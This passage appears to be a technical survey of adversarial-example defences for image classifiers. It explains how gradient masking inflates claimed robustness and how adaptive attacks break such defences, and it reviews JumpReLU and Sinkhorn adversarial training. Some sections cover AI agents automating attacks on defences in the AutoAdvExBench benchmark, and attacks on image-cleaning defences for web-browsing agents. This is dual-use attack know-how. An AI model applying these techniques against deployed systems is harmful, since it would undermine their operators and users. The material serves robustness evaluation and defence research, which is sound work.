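Vanishing and exploding gradients often come from defences that run an optimisation loop to turn the input into a similar, cleaner image. If the attacker searches only among images that the loop would leave unchanged, the gradient doesn't have to pass through the loop.

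### Nine defences from 2018

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), whose developers claimed white-box robustness but offered no formal proof. Seven of the defences relied on masked gradients. The team broke six of these completely and one partly, staying within the budgets the developers had set. The table gives some of the results, all for an L-infinity budget of 0.031.

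| Defence | Type of masking | Reported accuracy | Re-measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding, CIFAR-10 | Shattered | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | Shattered | 80% | 30% |
| Random resizing and padding, ImageNet | Stochastic | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, CIFAR-10 | Vanishing | 46% | 9% |

Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. The code changes in jumps, as rounded values do, so Athalye and colleagues replaced each jump with a ramp on the backward pass. The network in the second row was trained against a weak attack and did not learn to resist a stronger one. Its 30% accuracy is well below the 47% Athalye and colleagues measured for the MIT group's CIFAR-10 network, which used PGD training and no encoding.

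The randomised defence resizes each image to one of 32 sizes and pads it with zeros at a random position, which gives about 12,500 combinations. Its developers had dismissed an attack over a larger set of these combinations as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues sampled combinations at each step and averaged the gradients. They counted an attack as successful only if the network mislabelled the image in all ten runs, and accuracy still fell to zero.

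The two defences that did not mask their gradients both used adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues could not push the accuracy of either below what had been claimed. One was the MIT network, and the other kept only 15% accuracy at about half the perturbation budget.

### More steps and more restarts

Some defences fail under ordinary PGD if it runs for long enough. Adversarial logit pairing (ALP), introduced in the 2018 paper that first applied PGD training to ImageNet, adds a penalty to the training loss when the logits for an image differ from those for its adversarial version. The paper reported 27.9% accuracy on ImageNet at a budget of 16/255, against an attack that pushed each image towards a randomly chosen class. In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) raised the number of PGD steps in the published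 code from 20 to 100, and accuracy dropped significantly. With up to 1,000 steps, accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the network classified 98.6% of the images as the attacker's chosen class. ALP's developers accepted the result but said their figure came from different, unreleased networks.

Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, also tested two methods from the same paper that need less computation, including logit squeezing, which penalises large logits. They ran PGD first with default settings, then with more and usually larger steps, and finally with many restarts as well.

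| Network | Default PGD | Longer PGD, one start | Longer PGD, many starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| MNIST, PGD training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |
| CIFAR-10, logit squeezing | 27.0% | 7.0% | 1.7% |
| TinyImageNet, ALP | 31.8% | 10.0% | 3.6% |
| TinyImageNet, PGD training | 25.5% | 19.5% | 16.3% |

On TinyImageNet, the ALP network ranks above the PGD-trained network under default PGD but below it under the strongest attack. On MNIST, the strongest attack took 200 steps from each of 10,000 starting points, or two million gradients per digit, compared with 40 for the default. It also used steps of 50 on the 0–255 scale, about two-thirds of the perturbation budget. Steps that large can carry the attack over small dips in the loss where shorter steps would get stuck.

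PGD needed restarts here, although the MIT group had found that runs from different starting points end at almost the same loss. For the other low-compute method, clean logit pairing, Mosbach and colleagues found digits on which PGD reached a high loss only from a good starting point. The MIT result therefore depends on the network, and a tester cannot assume it holds for a new defence.

ALP did somewhat better when Mosbach and colleagues trained their own networks with it. On CIFAR-10, one ALP network kept 10.7% accuracy under the strongest attack, 3.4 points more than the best network with adversarial training alone. They left open whether the gain was real robustness or gradient masking that their attack had not overcome.

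### Thirteen defences with adaptive evaluations

Almost no new defences came with an adaptive evaluation in 2017, but a third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-examined 13 recent defences from leading conferences and reduced the accuracy of every one to substantially below what its developers had claimed. The developers had often reused an adaptive attack designed for an earlier defence without changing it to suit their own.

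One of the 13, k-winners-take-all, replaces ReLU with a function that keeps the k largest numbers in a layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which numbers remain, so the loss changes abruptly and its gradient is accurate only over a tiny distance. With adversarial training, the defence's reported accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 50.0% at a budget of 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues ran PGD for 400 steps instead of 40, but it seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance. They then averaged the gradient over 20,000 random perturbations at each of 100 steps, and accuracy fell to 0.16%.

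Another defence tries to detect adversarial examples by adding noise to the image and checking how the logits change. PGD drives the loss as high as it can, which leaves the network abnormally confident in the wrong class. Attacks that seek the smallest change, such as Carlini-Wagner, end so close to the decision boundary that noise often flips the label. The detector can recognise both patterns. Tramèr and colleagues kept PGD's steps but changed its goal to matching the logits of an ordinary image from another class. The developers had claimed a detection rate of 71.4%, but the detector caught 17% of the new adversarial examples, and none when the attack also averaged over the noise.

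A third defence took even less work to break. It passed its outputs through log(exp(y)), which equals y mathematically but makes the gradients numerically unstable, so an attacker only had to remove this step.

In most of these cases, the successful attack still used projected gradient steps but changed the gradient, the loss, the step size or the number of runs. The evidence therefore counts less against PGD as an algorithm than against PGD with fixed settings, which overstated the accuracy of the failed logit-pairing defences by 25 to 66 points. It also weakens the MIT group's conjecture that no first-order attack does much better than PGD. The attack on k-winners-take-all used only first derivatives and fooled the network on almost every image, whereas 400 steps of ordinary PGD did not reliably raise the loss. The conjecture may still hold for networks with informative gradients, like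 those of the MIT group.

### Warning signs

Several simple checks can reveal a failing attack. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a 2019 guide by Carlini and colleagues, lists some of the checks below, and Athalye and colleagues give a similar list. Most of the checks rely on the principle that an attack with more freedom or more information should never do worse.

| Observation | What it suggests |
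|---|---|
| A one-step attack beats an iterative one | The iterative attack has a bug or is stuck at a local maximum |
| A larger budget does not lower accuracy | The search is flawed, since every smaller perturbation is still allowed |
| Accuracy stays above zero with an unlimited budget | The attack fails even though adversarial examples certainly exist |
| An attack without gradients beats a white-box attack | The gradients are misleading |
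| Random perturbations succeed where PGD fails | Adversarial examples are common nearby, but the gradient does not lead to them |
| The loss does not mostly rise from step to step | The step size may be too large |

Some of the broken defences had shown these signs in their developers' own results. The adversarially trained thermometer network kept 80% accuracy under the white-box attack but only 67% on adversarial examples made on a different network. One of the 13 defences kept some accuracy on MNIST at a budget of 0.5, which is enough to turn every digit into uniform grey. Mosbach and colleagues saw the fourth sign in logit squeezing. On MNIST, an attack that estimates slopes from random changes to the image left 54.1% accuracy, while default PGD left 70.6%.

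The signs still appear in recent work. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) tested image classifiers for reading ballots and found that PGD and two related iterative attacks did not reduce one network to zero accuracy, even with a budget of 255/255. One of these attacks left the network at 16% accuracy on one dataset. On another dataset, the one-step attack did reach zero, so the iterative attacks failed two checks, by not reaching zero at that budget and by doing worse than a one-step attack. The remedy was to refine one of the iterative attacks, including its loss function.

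Passing the checks is weaker evidence than failing them. Tramèr and colleagues found no clear warning sign in the original evaluation of the noise-based detector, partly because its developers had reported little beyond detection rates. Running many standard attacks is no substitute for an adaptive one either. The developers of Sabre, a defence that filters the input image, tested it with five kinds of attack, including PGD and AutoAttack, but considered attacks designed specifically for Sabre outside the scope of their work. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) showed that fixing one line of code was enough to break the defence.

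### "Ensemble everything everywhere"

A 2024 defence that uses a rule called CrossMax seemed to have better evidence behind it. Attacking a blank image towards a class such as "cat" produced cat-like features, which suggested that the gradients were meaningful. The defence gives the network several noisy copies of a picture at different resolutions and attaches a small classifier to each of several layers. CrossMax combines the classifiers' logits by normalising them twice and taking the third-highest score for each class instead of the mean. The reported accuracy at a budget of 8/255 was 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100.

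Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defence with its official code. Before attacking it, they tested the original evaluation. They retrained the last layer so that every image was certain to have an adversarial example nearby, then ran the original attack, which found one for only 60% of the images. A better attack was clearly possible, and they built one from PGD in stages:

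| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Perturbation computed without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradient averaged over random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps, more draws and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Each stage builds on the one before. For the fourth row, Zhang and colleagues attacked a copy of the network that averages the logits of its layers, then applied the perturbations to the real defence. This produced the largest single drop on CIFAR-10, so much of the apparent robustness came from CrossMax masking the gradient. The cat-like features were real but were poor evidence of robustness. The figures are averages of ten runs on 100 images and vary by a few points between runs, far too little to explain the total drop.

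The first version of this re-evaluation had a bug. The attack ran in several stages and measured each stage's budget from the previous stage's output, so the perturbations could grow to ten times the permitted size. Stanislav Fort, one of the defence's developers, found the error. In the corrected PGD attack, one script saves the altered images and a separate script evaluates them against the original defence and data.

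### AI agents as attackers

Zhang and colleagues needed no new techniques, and Tramèr and colleagues had already described the problem with evaluations as methodological. Tramèr and colleagues nevertheless insisted that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because each must be tailored to its defence. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this claim with AI agents, which are language models that can write and run code. The benchmark contains 51 implementations of published defences, taken from research code, and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. An agent receives the code, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images. It succeeds if it cuts the defence's accuracy to less than half of what it is on unaltered images.

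The agents had four steps to complete for each defence: get it running, make it differentiable, carry out a one-step attack and extend that attack to PGD. The best agent on research code, which used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, completed the first step for 31 of the 51 defences, the second for 22, the third for 13 and the fourth for 11. Most failures therefore came before any attack began, often because the agent could not rewrite complicated image processing in a usable form. In one case it replaced a non-differentiable operation with a made-up gradient that added up the input pixels. When PGD failed because of masked gradients, the agent never found the right fix. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an outdated version of TensorFlow, because the agents kept calling functions that version does not have.

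In the conference version of the benchmark, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report better results with newer models. Claude Opus 4 broke 79% of the simplified defences and 30% of those in research code, and an ensemble of agents broke 87% and 37%. Some of the defences already had published attacks, which the models may have seen in training. But an early agent did not do significantly better when given the attack paper, so memory probably explains little of the success. These figures date from mid-2025 and almost certainly understate what current agents can do. The claim that adaptive attacks cannot be automated already looks too strong, at least for defences with clean code.

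### Recurrences in 2026

The same weakness has appeared in defences for AI agents that read web pages as images. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested two ways of cleaning such images that need little computation. On 60 web-shop pages, JPEG compression gave 40.0% accuracy against an attacker who did not know about the defence, and adding random noise gave 39.6%. An adaptive attacker reduced these to 8.3% and 12.1%. The adaptive attack used BPDA to get a gradient through the compression and averaged over two draws of the noise at each step. Athalye and colleagues had applied both techniques in 2018.

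Privacy research has had a similar problem. Like PGD, model inversion attacks follow gradients, but they do so to reconstruct the images a network was trained on. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) found that developers of privacy defences had changed these gradients but kept testing with fixed attacks and settings. With simple adaptive changes, the attacks recovered substantially more of the private data.

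## JumpReLU and the effect of attack strength on a measured gain

Masked gradients sometimes let an attack succeed but make it return a larger perturbation than necessary. A tester who compares perturbation sizes then credits the defence with robustness it lacks. This may have happened with JumpReLU. Erichson and colleagues tested it with several attacks and measured gains of very different sizes.

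JumpReLU replaces the ReLUs in an already trained network with a function that passes on only numbers above a threshold κ:

J(z) = z if z > κ, and 0 otherwise

With a threshold of κ = 0, JumpReLU is an ordinary ReLU. The user chooses κ using validation images, without retraining the network. Raising the threshold lowers accuracy on unaltered images, but the loss is usually small. On an adversarially trained wide residual network (WideResNet) for CIFAR-10, a threshold of 0.07 lowered accuracy from 93.72% to 93.01%.

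The threshold κ is meant to filter out the small changes from an adversarial perturbation that accumulate across a network. If κ is 0.07 and a perturbation raises a unit's input from 0 to 0.05, the unit still outputs 0. But units just above the threshold become more sensitive. When the input falls from 0.08 to 0.06, a ReLU's output falls by 0.02 and a JumpReLU's by 0.08. The smallest perturbation that fools the network could therefore be larger or smaller than with ReLU. The gradient doesn't reflect the jump, because it is 0 below the threshold and 1 above it.

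### Attacks and settings

Erichson and colleagues tested one network on MNIST and three on CIFAR-10, each in an ordinary and an adversarially trained version. They trained the adversarial versions on a mix of unaltered images and examples from the one-step fast gradient sign method. On CIFAR-10 they ran PGD and DeepFool for 7 steps and the trust-region attack for 1,000.

The JumpReLU experiments used the trust-region attack in place of Carlini-Wagner, which at 300 adversarial examples an hour would have needed about 33 hours for the 10,000 test images on one network, or three weeks for all eight networks with and without JumpReLU. The JumpReLU paper cites the trust-region paper's finding that the two attacks need similar perturbations. But that comparison covered only L2 attacks on undefended networks, so Carlini-Wagner might have done better or worse in these experiments. Zhewei Yao and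 Michael Mahoney worked on both papers, but this is little reason to suspect bias, since the attack they helped design gave some of the least favourable results for their own defence.

### White-box results

The table shows each result before and after the switch to JumpReLU. The PGD column gives accuracy. The other two columns give the average relative perturbation that the attack needed, with the factor by which that perturbation grew. MobileNetV2 is a compact network design.

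| Network | PGD accuracy | DeepFool, L-infinity | Trust region |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 66.69% → 83.21% | 17.9% → 34.1% (1.9) | 18.9% → 25.0% (1.3) |
| MNIST, adversarially trained | 91.39% → 94.36% | 28.4% → 46.6% (1.6) | 24.7% → 32.8% (1.3) |
| Small CIFAR-10 network, ordinary | 6.38% → 18.56% | 1.2% → 9.8% (8.2) | 1.3% → 1.7% (1.3) |
| Small CIFAR-10 network, adversarially trained | 51.88% → 56.70% | 3.6% → 13.2% (3.7) | 3.6% → 4.3% (1.2) |
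| WideResNet, ordinary | 0.37% → 0.95% | 1.4% → 14.3% (10.2) | 1.3% → 1.9% (1.5) |
| WideResNet, adversarially trained | 60.43% → 67.89% | 6.4% → 44.4% (6.9) | 4.8% → 6.1% (1.3) |
| MobileNetV2, ordinary | 0.74% → 0.92% | 0.7% → 5.3% (7.6) | 0.7% → 1.0% (1.4) |
| MobileNetV2, adversarially trained | 53.98% → 59.66% | 4.7% → 62.6% (13.3) | 4.1% → 4.9% (1.2) |

DeepFool and the trust-region attack reduced every network to 0% accuracy, with or without JumpReLU. Neither attack limits the size of its perturbations, so any difference between the networks has to appear in the size of the perturbations they used.

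On the adversarially trained WideResNet, JumpReLU made the required perturbation about 7 times as large when measured with DeepFool and 1.3 times as large when measured with the trust-region attack. The trust-region figure is better evidence. Its perturbations fooled the network on every image, so the average smallest perturbation that fools the JumpReLU version is at most 6.1%. DeepFool's figure was 44.4% because it missed those smaller perturbations. Erichson and colleagues do not say which norm the trust-region attack used, but this hardly affects the conclusion, since DeepFool's L2 average was 43.8%.

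The factor of 1.3 is also uncertain because it is the ratio of two upper limits. The true factor is smaller, and could be below 1, if the trust-region attack overshoots more on the network with jumps than on the original, and larger if the reverse is true.

Some of DeepFool's averages are too large to be plausible minimum distances. If an image's brightest value is close to 1, the average of 62.6% on MobileNetV2 is larger than a change of 0.5, which is enough to turn any picture uniform grey.

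Erichson and colleagues argue that perturbations of 6.1% are perceptible, which would make the attack less useful in practice. If the figure is an L-infinity size, it corresponds to about 16 on the 0–255 scale, which Bouniot and colleagues judged barely detectable on CIFAR-10.

An average distance doesn't determine robust accuracy at a given budget either. If every image needed a perturbation of 6.1%, robust accuracy at a budget of 3% would be 100%. If half the images needed 2% and the other half 10.2%, the average would be the same, but robust accuracy would be 50%. Readers could have plotted robust accuracy against budget if the distances for individual images had been published.

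### How a jump can mislead DeepFool

A small example shows how a threshold can inflate DeepFool's result without making the classifier more robust. Suppose that raising one pixel value by t gives the margin

0.3 − 0.5t − J(0.1 + 2t)

where the last term is one unit's contribution to the rival class's logit. With an ordinary ReLU, this unit is on from the start. The margin begins at 0.2, falls by 2.5 per unit of change and reaches zero at t = 0.08.

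With a threshold of 0.2, the unit is initially off. The margin begins at 0.3 and at first falls at a rate of only 0.5, so DeepFool predicts that the boundary is 0.6 away. But the unit turns on just after t = 0.05, and from there the margin is the same as with the ReLU, so the true distance is still 0.08.

| | ReLU | JumpReLU |
|---|---|---|
| True distance | 0.080 | 0.080 |
| DeepFool | 0.082 | 0.612 |
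| Trust region, starting radius 0.03 | 0.090 | 0.090 |

DeepFool takes one step of 0.6 and stops because the label is now wrong, so its result grows by a factor of 7.5. The trust-region attack takes shorter steps, so it passes the threshold before it has moved far. It returns 0.09 for both versions, whether its radius stays fixed or doubles.

The CIFAR-10 results fit this explanation. On the ordinary WideResNet, switching to JumpReLU raised the perturbation DeepFool needed from 1.4% to 14.3%, but raised the perturbation the trust-region attack needed only from 1.3% to 1.9%. If JumpReLU had simply moved the boundary further away, both figures should have grown by similar factors.

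The inflated distances may also have helped in a detection test. Erichson and colleagues combined JumpReLU with an adversarial-example detector, scored on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. JumpReLU raised the score from 73.4 to 78.2 against L-infinity DeepFool, but only from 72.5 to 74.7 against the trust-region attack, whose perturbations had grown much less.

### Doubts about the PGD gain

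JumpReLU raised the adversarially trained WideResNet's accuracy under PGD by 7.5 points, but the attack ran for only seven steps. Erichson and colleagues found that PGD needs more steps to reach the same success rate against JumpReLU, and they count this as an advantage because the attacker needs more computation. The extra time is modest, since seven steps took about five minutes on the JumpReLU version and four on the original. Because PGD needs more steps against JumpReLU, part of the measured gain may disappear in a longer attack.

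In another experiment, reported in the 2020 conference version of their paper, Erichson and colleagues used enough PGD steps to fool the network on almost every image. A CIFAR-10 network with a JumpReLU threshold of 0.4 kept only 0.06% accuracy. The small CIFAR-10 network with ordinary training and the same threshold had kept 18.56% after seven steps. The longer attack may have made larger changes as well as searching better, because the paper gives a step size of 0.01 but no overall budget. Seven such steps could change a pixel value by 0.07, more than twice the usual CIFAR-10 budget.

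The missing budget also makes comparisons with other defences unreliable. Erichson and colleagues compare their 67.89% with 50.0% for the MIT network and 65.67% for thermometer encoding. The MIT figure comes from PGD with a budget of 8/255, and Athalye and colleagues had already shown that thermometer encoding masks its gradients. Even the 60.43% before the switch to JumpReLU is surprisingly high for a network trained on one-step examples, since seven PGD steps had reduced the MIT group's one-step-trained network to 0% accuracy. The training may have worked better here, or the attack may have been weaker.

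### Transferring examples from the original network

Erichson and colleagues also made adversarial examples on the ReLU networks and tried them on the JumpReLU versions. The adversarially trained JumpReLU WideResNet correctly classified 35.3% of the trust-region examples and 28.6% of the L-infinity DeepFool examples, all of which had fooled the original network. Much of this gain may come from such attacks stopping at or near the decision boundary. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) points out that an adversarial example there can fail after even a small change to the classifier. Switching to JumpReLU is one such change, so it could make many of these examples fail without making new ones harder to find.

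On the WideResNet trained without adversarial examples, PGD examples made on the original network left the JumpReLU version with 0.39% accuracy, while PGD run directly on the JumpReLU version left 0.95%. A transferred attack that beats a white-box one is a sign of masked gradients, but this difference is too small to be strong evidence of them. The paper lists the original network's accuracy under PGD as 0.0% in one table and 0.37% in another, so the settings may have differed. With adversarial training, the direct attack was stronger, leaving 67.89% accuracy compared with 70.25% for the transferred attack.

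Transfers between thresholds were less symmetrical. On CIFAR-10, examples made on a network with a threshold of 0.3 reduced the accuracy of a network with a threshold of 0.4 to 12.4%, while examples made at 0.4 reduced accuracy at 0.3 to 50.6%. One explanation is that examples made at the higher threshold rely on jumps that the other network does not have. Another is that higher thresholds give less useful gradients. In either case, an attacker facing a network with a high threshold could try taking gradients from a copy with a lower threshold.

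### Random thresholds

Another version of the network draws a new random threshold for every forward pass, between 60% and 100% of a chosen maximum. With a maximum of 0.09, the adversarially trained WideResNet kept 71.82% accuracy under PGD. The trust-region attack needed an average perturbation of 18.1%, up from 6.1%, and fooled the network in only 70.73% of cases. Erichson and colleagues concluded that randomness can improve robustness, and that perturbations this large make the attack useless because they are easy to detect. They also acknowledged that random thresholds lead to obfuscated gradients (also called masked gradients), which do not guarantee safety. The conference version leaves out the random thresholds.

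The failures reflect the limits of the attack more than the strength of the defence. DeepFool fooled this network on every image, with an average perturbation of 44.5%. Adversarial examples therefore existed for the images on which the trust-region attack failed, though their perturbations may have been large.

The trust-region attack's stopping rule could explain why it failed where the cruder DeepFool succeeded. The network's threshold varies randomly between 0.054 and 0.09 from pass to pass. Suppose a perturbation fools the network only when the threshold is above 0.08, which happens in 28% of passes. The attack stops the first time this happens, but on a later pass the network has a 72% chance of giving the correct label. DeepFool overshoots so far that its examples may work at any threshold. Random thresholds also interfere with how the attack adjusts its trust-region radius. The margins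 before and after a step are measured at different thresholds, so even a good prediction can look poor.

An adaptive attacker would average the gradient over many random thresholds and continue until the image fooled the network in repeated passes. Erichson and colleagues did not report such a test. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue that randomised defences can pass the standard checks even when their apparent robustness comes from masked gradients, so those checks cannot replace an adaptive attack. Boytsov (2025) measured 90.8% accuracy for a randomised ensemble on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, a standard attack, but 18.2% under an adaptive one.

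### Adaptive attacks on similar defences

Nobody appears to have published an adaptive evaluation of JumpReLU since 2019. The closest evidence comes from stochastic activation pruning, which also modifies an already trained network. It randomly sets some units to zero and is more likely to keep those with large outputs. Athalye and colleagues reported breaking it in 2018. Dhillon and Carlini (2020) found that the 2018 implementation had weakened the defence by not averaging its output over several passes, as they reported in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning*.

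The original attack made the corrected version classify fewer than half the images as the target class, even after more than 10,000 steps. Examples made on the undefended network succeeded 70% of the time. Dhillon and Carlini therefore kept the pruning in the forward pass but took the gradients from the undefended network. This reduced accuracy to 0.1% on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031. They warn that replacing gradients in this way often makes an attack worse, so it might not work against JumpReLU.

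The k-winners-take-all defence also resembles JumpReLU in having an activation function that jumps. Tramèr and colleagues found that an adversarially trained network was less robust with this defence than without it. JumpReLU may be less disruptive, since the trust-region attack could still find small perturbations by following its gradients. A network may therefore keep the robustness it gained from adversarial training after switching to JumpReLU, even if JumpReLU adds none.

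The method that broke stochastic activation pruning would be easy to try on JumpReLU, because a white-box attacker always has access to the original network. In the one-pixel example, using the ReLU's gradient would reduce DeepFool's result from 0.612 to 0.122, which would remove most of the apparent gain but still leave the result above the true distance of 0.08.

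## Sinkhorn adversarial training and rankings that depend on the attack

JumpReLU did better than ReLU under every white-box attack, and only the size of the gain varied. But when Bouniot and colleagues compared four kinds of adversarial training in 2021, the best one depended on the attack. They called PGD the most efficient bounded attack and the trust-region attack the most efficient unbounded one, and ran both against every defence they trained.

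All four defences train on adversarial examples made with 7-step L-infinity PGD. Mądry's method uses only these examples, while mixed training adds the unaltered images to each batch. Adversarial training with domain adaptation (ATDA) adds a penalty to mixed training when the network's outputs on unaltered and adversarial images differ in their means or covariances.

The fourth defence, Sinkhorn adversarial training (SAT), is Bouniot and colleagues' own. It trains on adversarial examples alone and compares the full set of outputs for unaltered images with the full set for adversarial ones. The comparison uses optimal transport, a theory about the most efficient way to move one collection of points onto another. Suppose each output were a single number, with values of 1 and 3 for two unaltered images and 2 and 5 for the adversarial ones. Moving 1 to 2 and 3 to 5 gives a total squared distance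 of 1 + 4 = 5. The other matching gives 16 + 1 = 17, so the transport cost is the smaller total, 5.

Finding the optimal matching is slow for large sets, so SAT uses a smoothed version that splits each point among several destinations, with σ controlling the smoothing. Smoothing makes the distance from a set to itself nonzero, so the Sinkhorn divergence subtracts half of this distance for each set. The training loss is the cross-entropy on the adversarial images plus the divergence.

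### The area under the accuracy curve

Bouniot and colleagues also proposed a measure of robustness that doesn't depend on a single budget. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) had already argued for treating robustness as a function of the budget. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, later showed on CIFAR-10 that the ranking of classifiers can change with the budget. They tested four small networks, each trained with a different defence. The one with PGD training was the most accurate at a budget of 1/255, with 62%, and the least accurate at 8/255, with 8%. Of the 22 recent conference papers they checked, 12 gave results for only one budget.

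The area under the accuracy curve (AUAC) is the average accuracy over all budgets from 0 to a chosen maximum:

AUAC = (1/ε_max) · ∫ accuracy(ε) dε, from ε = 0 to ε_max

The code that Bouniot, Audigier and Loesch published includes an example with accuracies of 96%, 64.95%, 34.52%, 16.73%, 7.81% and 3.73% at budgets of 0 to 5. Joining these points with straight lines makes five strips under the curve. The first has an area of (96 + 64.95)/2 = 80.5, and all five add up to 173.9. Dividing by 5 gives an AUAC of 34.8%.

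With an unbounded attack, an image that needs a perturbation of size d contributes d to the area, or ε_max if d is larger. The AUAC is therefore the average of these capped distances divided by ε_max. The ten images in the first section had distances of 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 9, 11, 14 and 20. With ε_max = 16, the capped distances average 6.7, which gives an AUAC of 41.9%. With ε_max = 30, the average is 7.1 and the AUAC is 23.7%.

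### Results under PGD and the trust-region attack

Bouniot and colleagues tested with 10 iterations of PGD and 2,000 of the trust-region attack. The table gives the AUAC up to a budget of 16 for wide residual networks trained with a budget of 8.

| Training | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-10, trust region | CIFAR-100, PGD | CIFAR-100, trust region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.80% | 11.23% | 6.03% | 5.34% |
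| Mądry | 49.37% | 52.05% | 27.27% | 27.25% |
| Mixed | 49.27% | 52.22% | 27.80% | 27.95% |
| ATDA | 46.19% | 50.94% | 28.59% | 30.15% |
| SAT | 51.93% | 56.29% | 29.69% | 27.80% |

On CIFAR-10, SAT leads under both attacks. On CIFAR-100, it is first under PGD but third of the four defences under the trust-region attack. There it trails mixed training by 0.15 points, which could easily come from chance differences between training runs, but it also trails ATDA by 2.35 points. In their conference slides, Bouniot and colleagues call SAT the most robust defence and note beneath that claim that the evaluation "also depends on the attack considered".

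SAT's first place on CIFAR-100 under PGD also depends on σ. Bouniot and colleagues compared five values of σ by their AUAC under PGD, chose σ = 1, and reported its AUAC, the highest at 29.69%, in the table. With σ = 10 the AUAC was 28.55%, just below ATDA's 28.59%. They also trained the SAT networks for 400 passes through the data and the others for 200, because they said SAT took longer to converge. Routine training settings can affect robust accuracy considerably, so SAT's leads of one to three points under PGD are weak evidence that the Sinkhorn divergence itself helps.

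Ten iterations is also a short test, since white-box attacks at a budget of 8/255 generally need up to 100 or 1,000 iterations to converge, according to Carlini and colleagues. They warn that testing a defence with the same attack used to train it is likely to overstate its robustness. SAT's penalty also resembles that of adversarial logit pairing, a defence that failed when PGD was run for longer.

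### The training budget on CIFAR-100

The paper's table and accuracy curves for CIFAR-100 under PGD almost certainly come from different networks, which would explain why the table's caption gives a training budget of 8 and the curves' caption gives 4. SAT's AUAC in the table matches the one in the comparison of σ values, which used a training budget of 8. In that comparison, SAT had 42.46% accuracy at a test budget of 2 and 28.77% at 8. The network in the accuracy curves had 42.09% at a test budget of 4. For one network to produce all three figures, its accuracy would have to fall by less than half a point between test budgets of 2 and 4, then by about 13 points between 4 and 8.

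Bouniot and colleagues did not publish AUACs under PGD for the networks trained with a budget of 4, but they gave CIFAR-100 accuracies at a test budget of 4. The other two columns are AUACs over test budgets up to 16.

| Training, budget 4 | CIFAR-10, trust region | CIFAR-100, trust region | CIFAR-100, PGD accuracy at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry | 52.56% | 26.76% | 39.91% |
| Mixed | 51.50% | 25.76% | 39.80% |
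| ATDA | 49.43% | 30.82% | 40.64% |
| SAT | 54.80% | 29.71% | 42.09% |

The difference in rankings on CIFAR-100 recurs at the smaller training budget. SAT ranks above ATDA under PGD but below it under the trust-region attack, where SAT is now second instead of third.

### Whether the trust-region attack was stronger

Bouniot and colleagues call unbounded attacks the most effective because they always find an adversarial example given enough time. But without a limit on perturbation size, the only measure of an attack's strength is how small its perturbations are. If the trust-region attack had found the smallest perturbation for every image, no other attack in the same norm could have given a lower AUAC. PGD gives a lower AUAC than the trust-region attack on all five CIFAR-10 networks, by 2.4 to 4.8 points, and on two of the five CIFAR-100 networks.

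This argument holds only if both attacks used the same norm. The PGD attack used L-infinity, but the paper does not name the norm for the trust-region tests. The published code supports both L2 and L-infinity. The example command for CIFAR-10 in *TRAttack*, the trust-region attack's own code, sets L-infinity and the same limit of 2,000 iterations.

The perturbation sizes also suggest that the norm is L-infinity. An AUAC of 11.23% means that fooling the ordinary CIFAR-10 network took an average perturbation of 1.8 on the 0–255 scale. On a similar network, Yao and colleagues measured an L-infinity average of at most 1.4. Their L2 average was 0.72% of the image's norm, or roughly 51 on the 0–255 scale for a mid-grey picture. If the budgets had been measured in L2, most attacks would have failed at every budget up to 16, and the AUAC would have been close to the network's ordinary accuracy.

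Relative L2 sizes are harder to rule out, since 0.72% of 255 is also 1.8 and *TRAttack* reports relative sizes. But Bouniot and colleagues define the size of a perturbation as its plain norm, so L-infinity is the most likely reading. If they used relative L2 sizes, the sizes for the two attacks measure different things and their AUACs are not comparable.

If perturbations were measured in the L-infinity norm, the trust-region attack missed smaller perturbations that PGD found, although it could use more computation. Running 10-step PGD at every whole-number budget up to 16 takes 160 gradients per image, whereas the trust-region attack could take up to 2,000 steps. This may be because the trust-region attack stops at the first wrong label without trying to shrink the perturbation. Any image on which it ran out of steps would also count as correctly classified at every budget.

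On CIFAR-100, SAT's AUAC was 1.9 points lower under the trust-region attack than under PGD, so PGD had missed smaller perturbations on that network. The ranking changed because PGD overstated SAT's robustness by at least 1.9 points and the trust-region attack overstated ATDA's by at least 1.6.

### The worst case for each image

An attacker can run both attacks on an image and keep the smaller perturbation, so a fair comparison should average the smaller perturbation for each image. Carlini and colleagues recommend this in their 2019 guide. They also say it is not useful to find that one defence is more robust against one attack and a second defence is more robust against another. The CIFAR-100 result is a finding of this kind.

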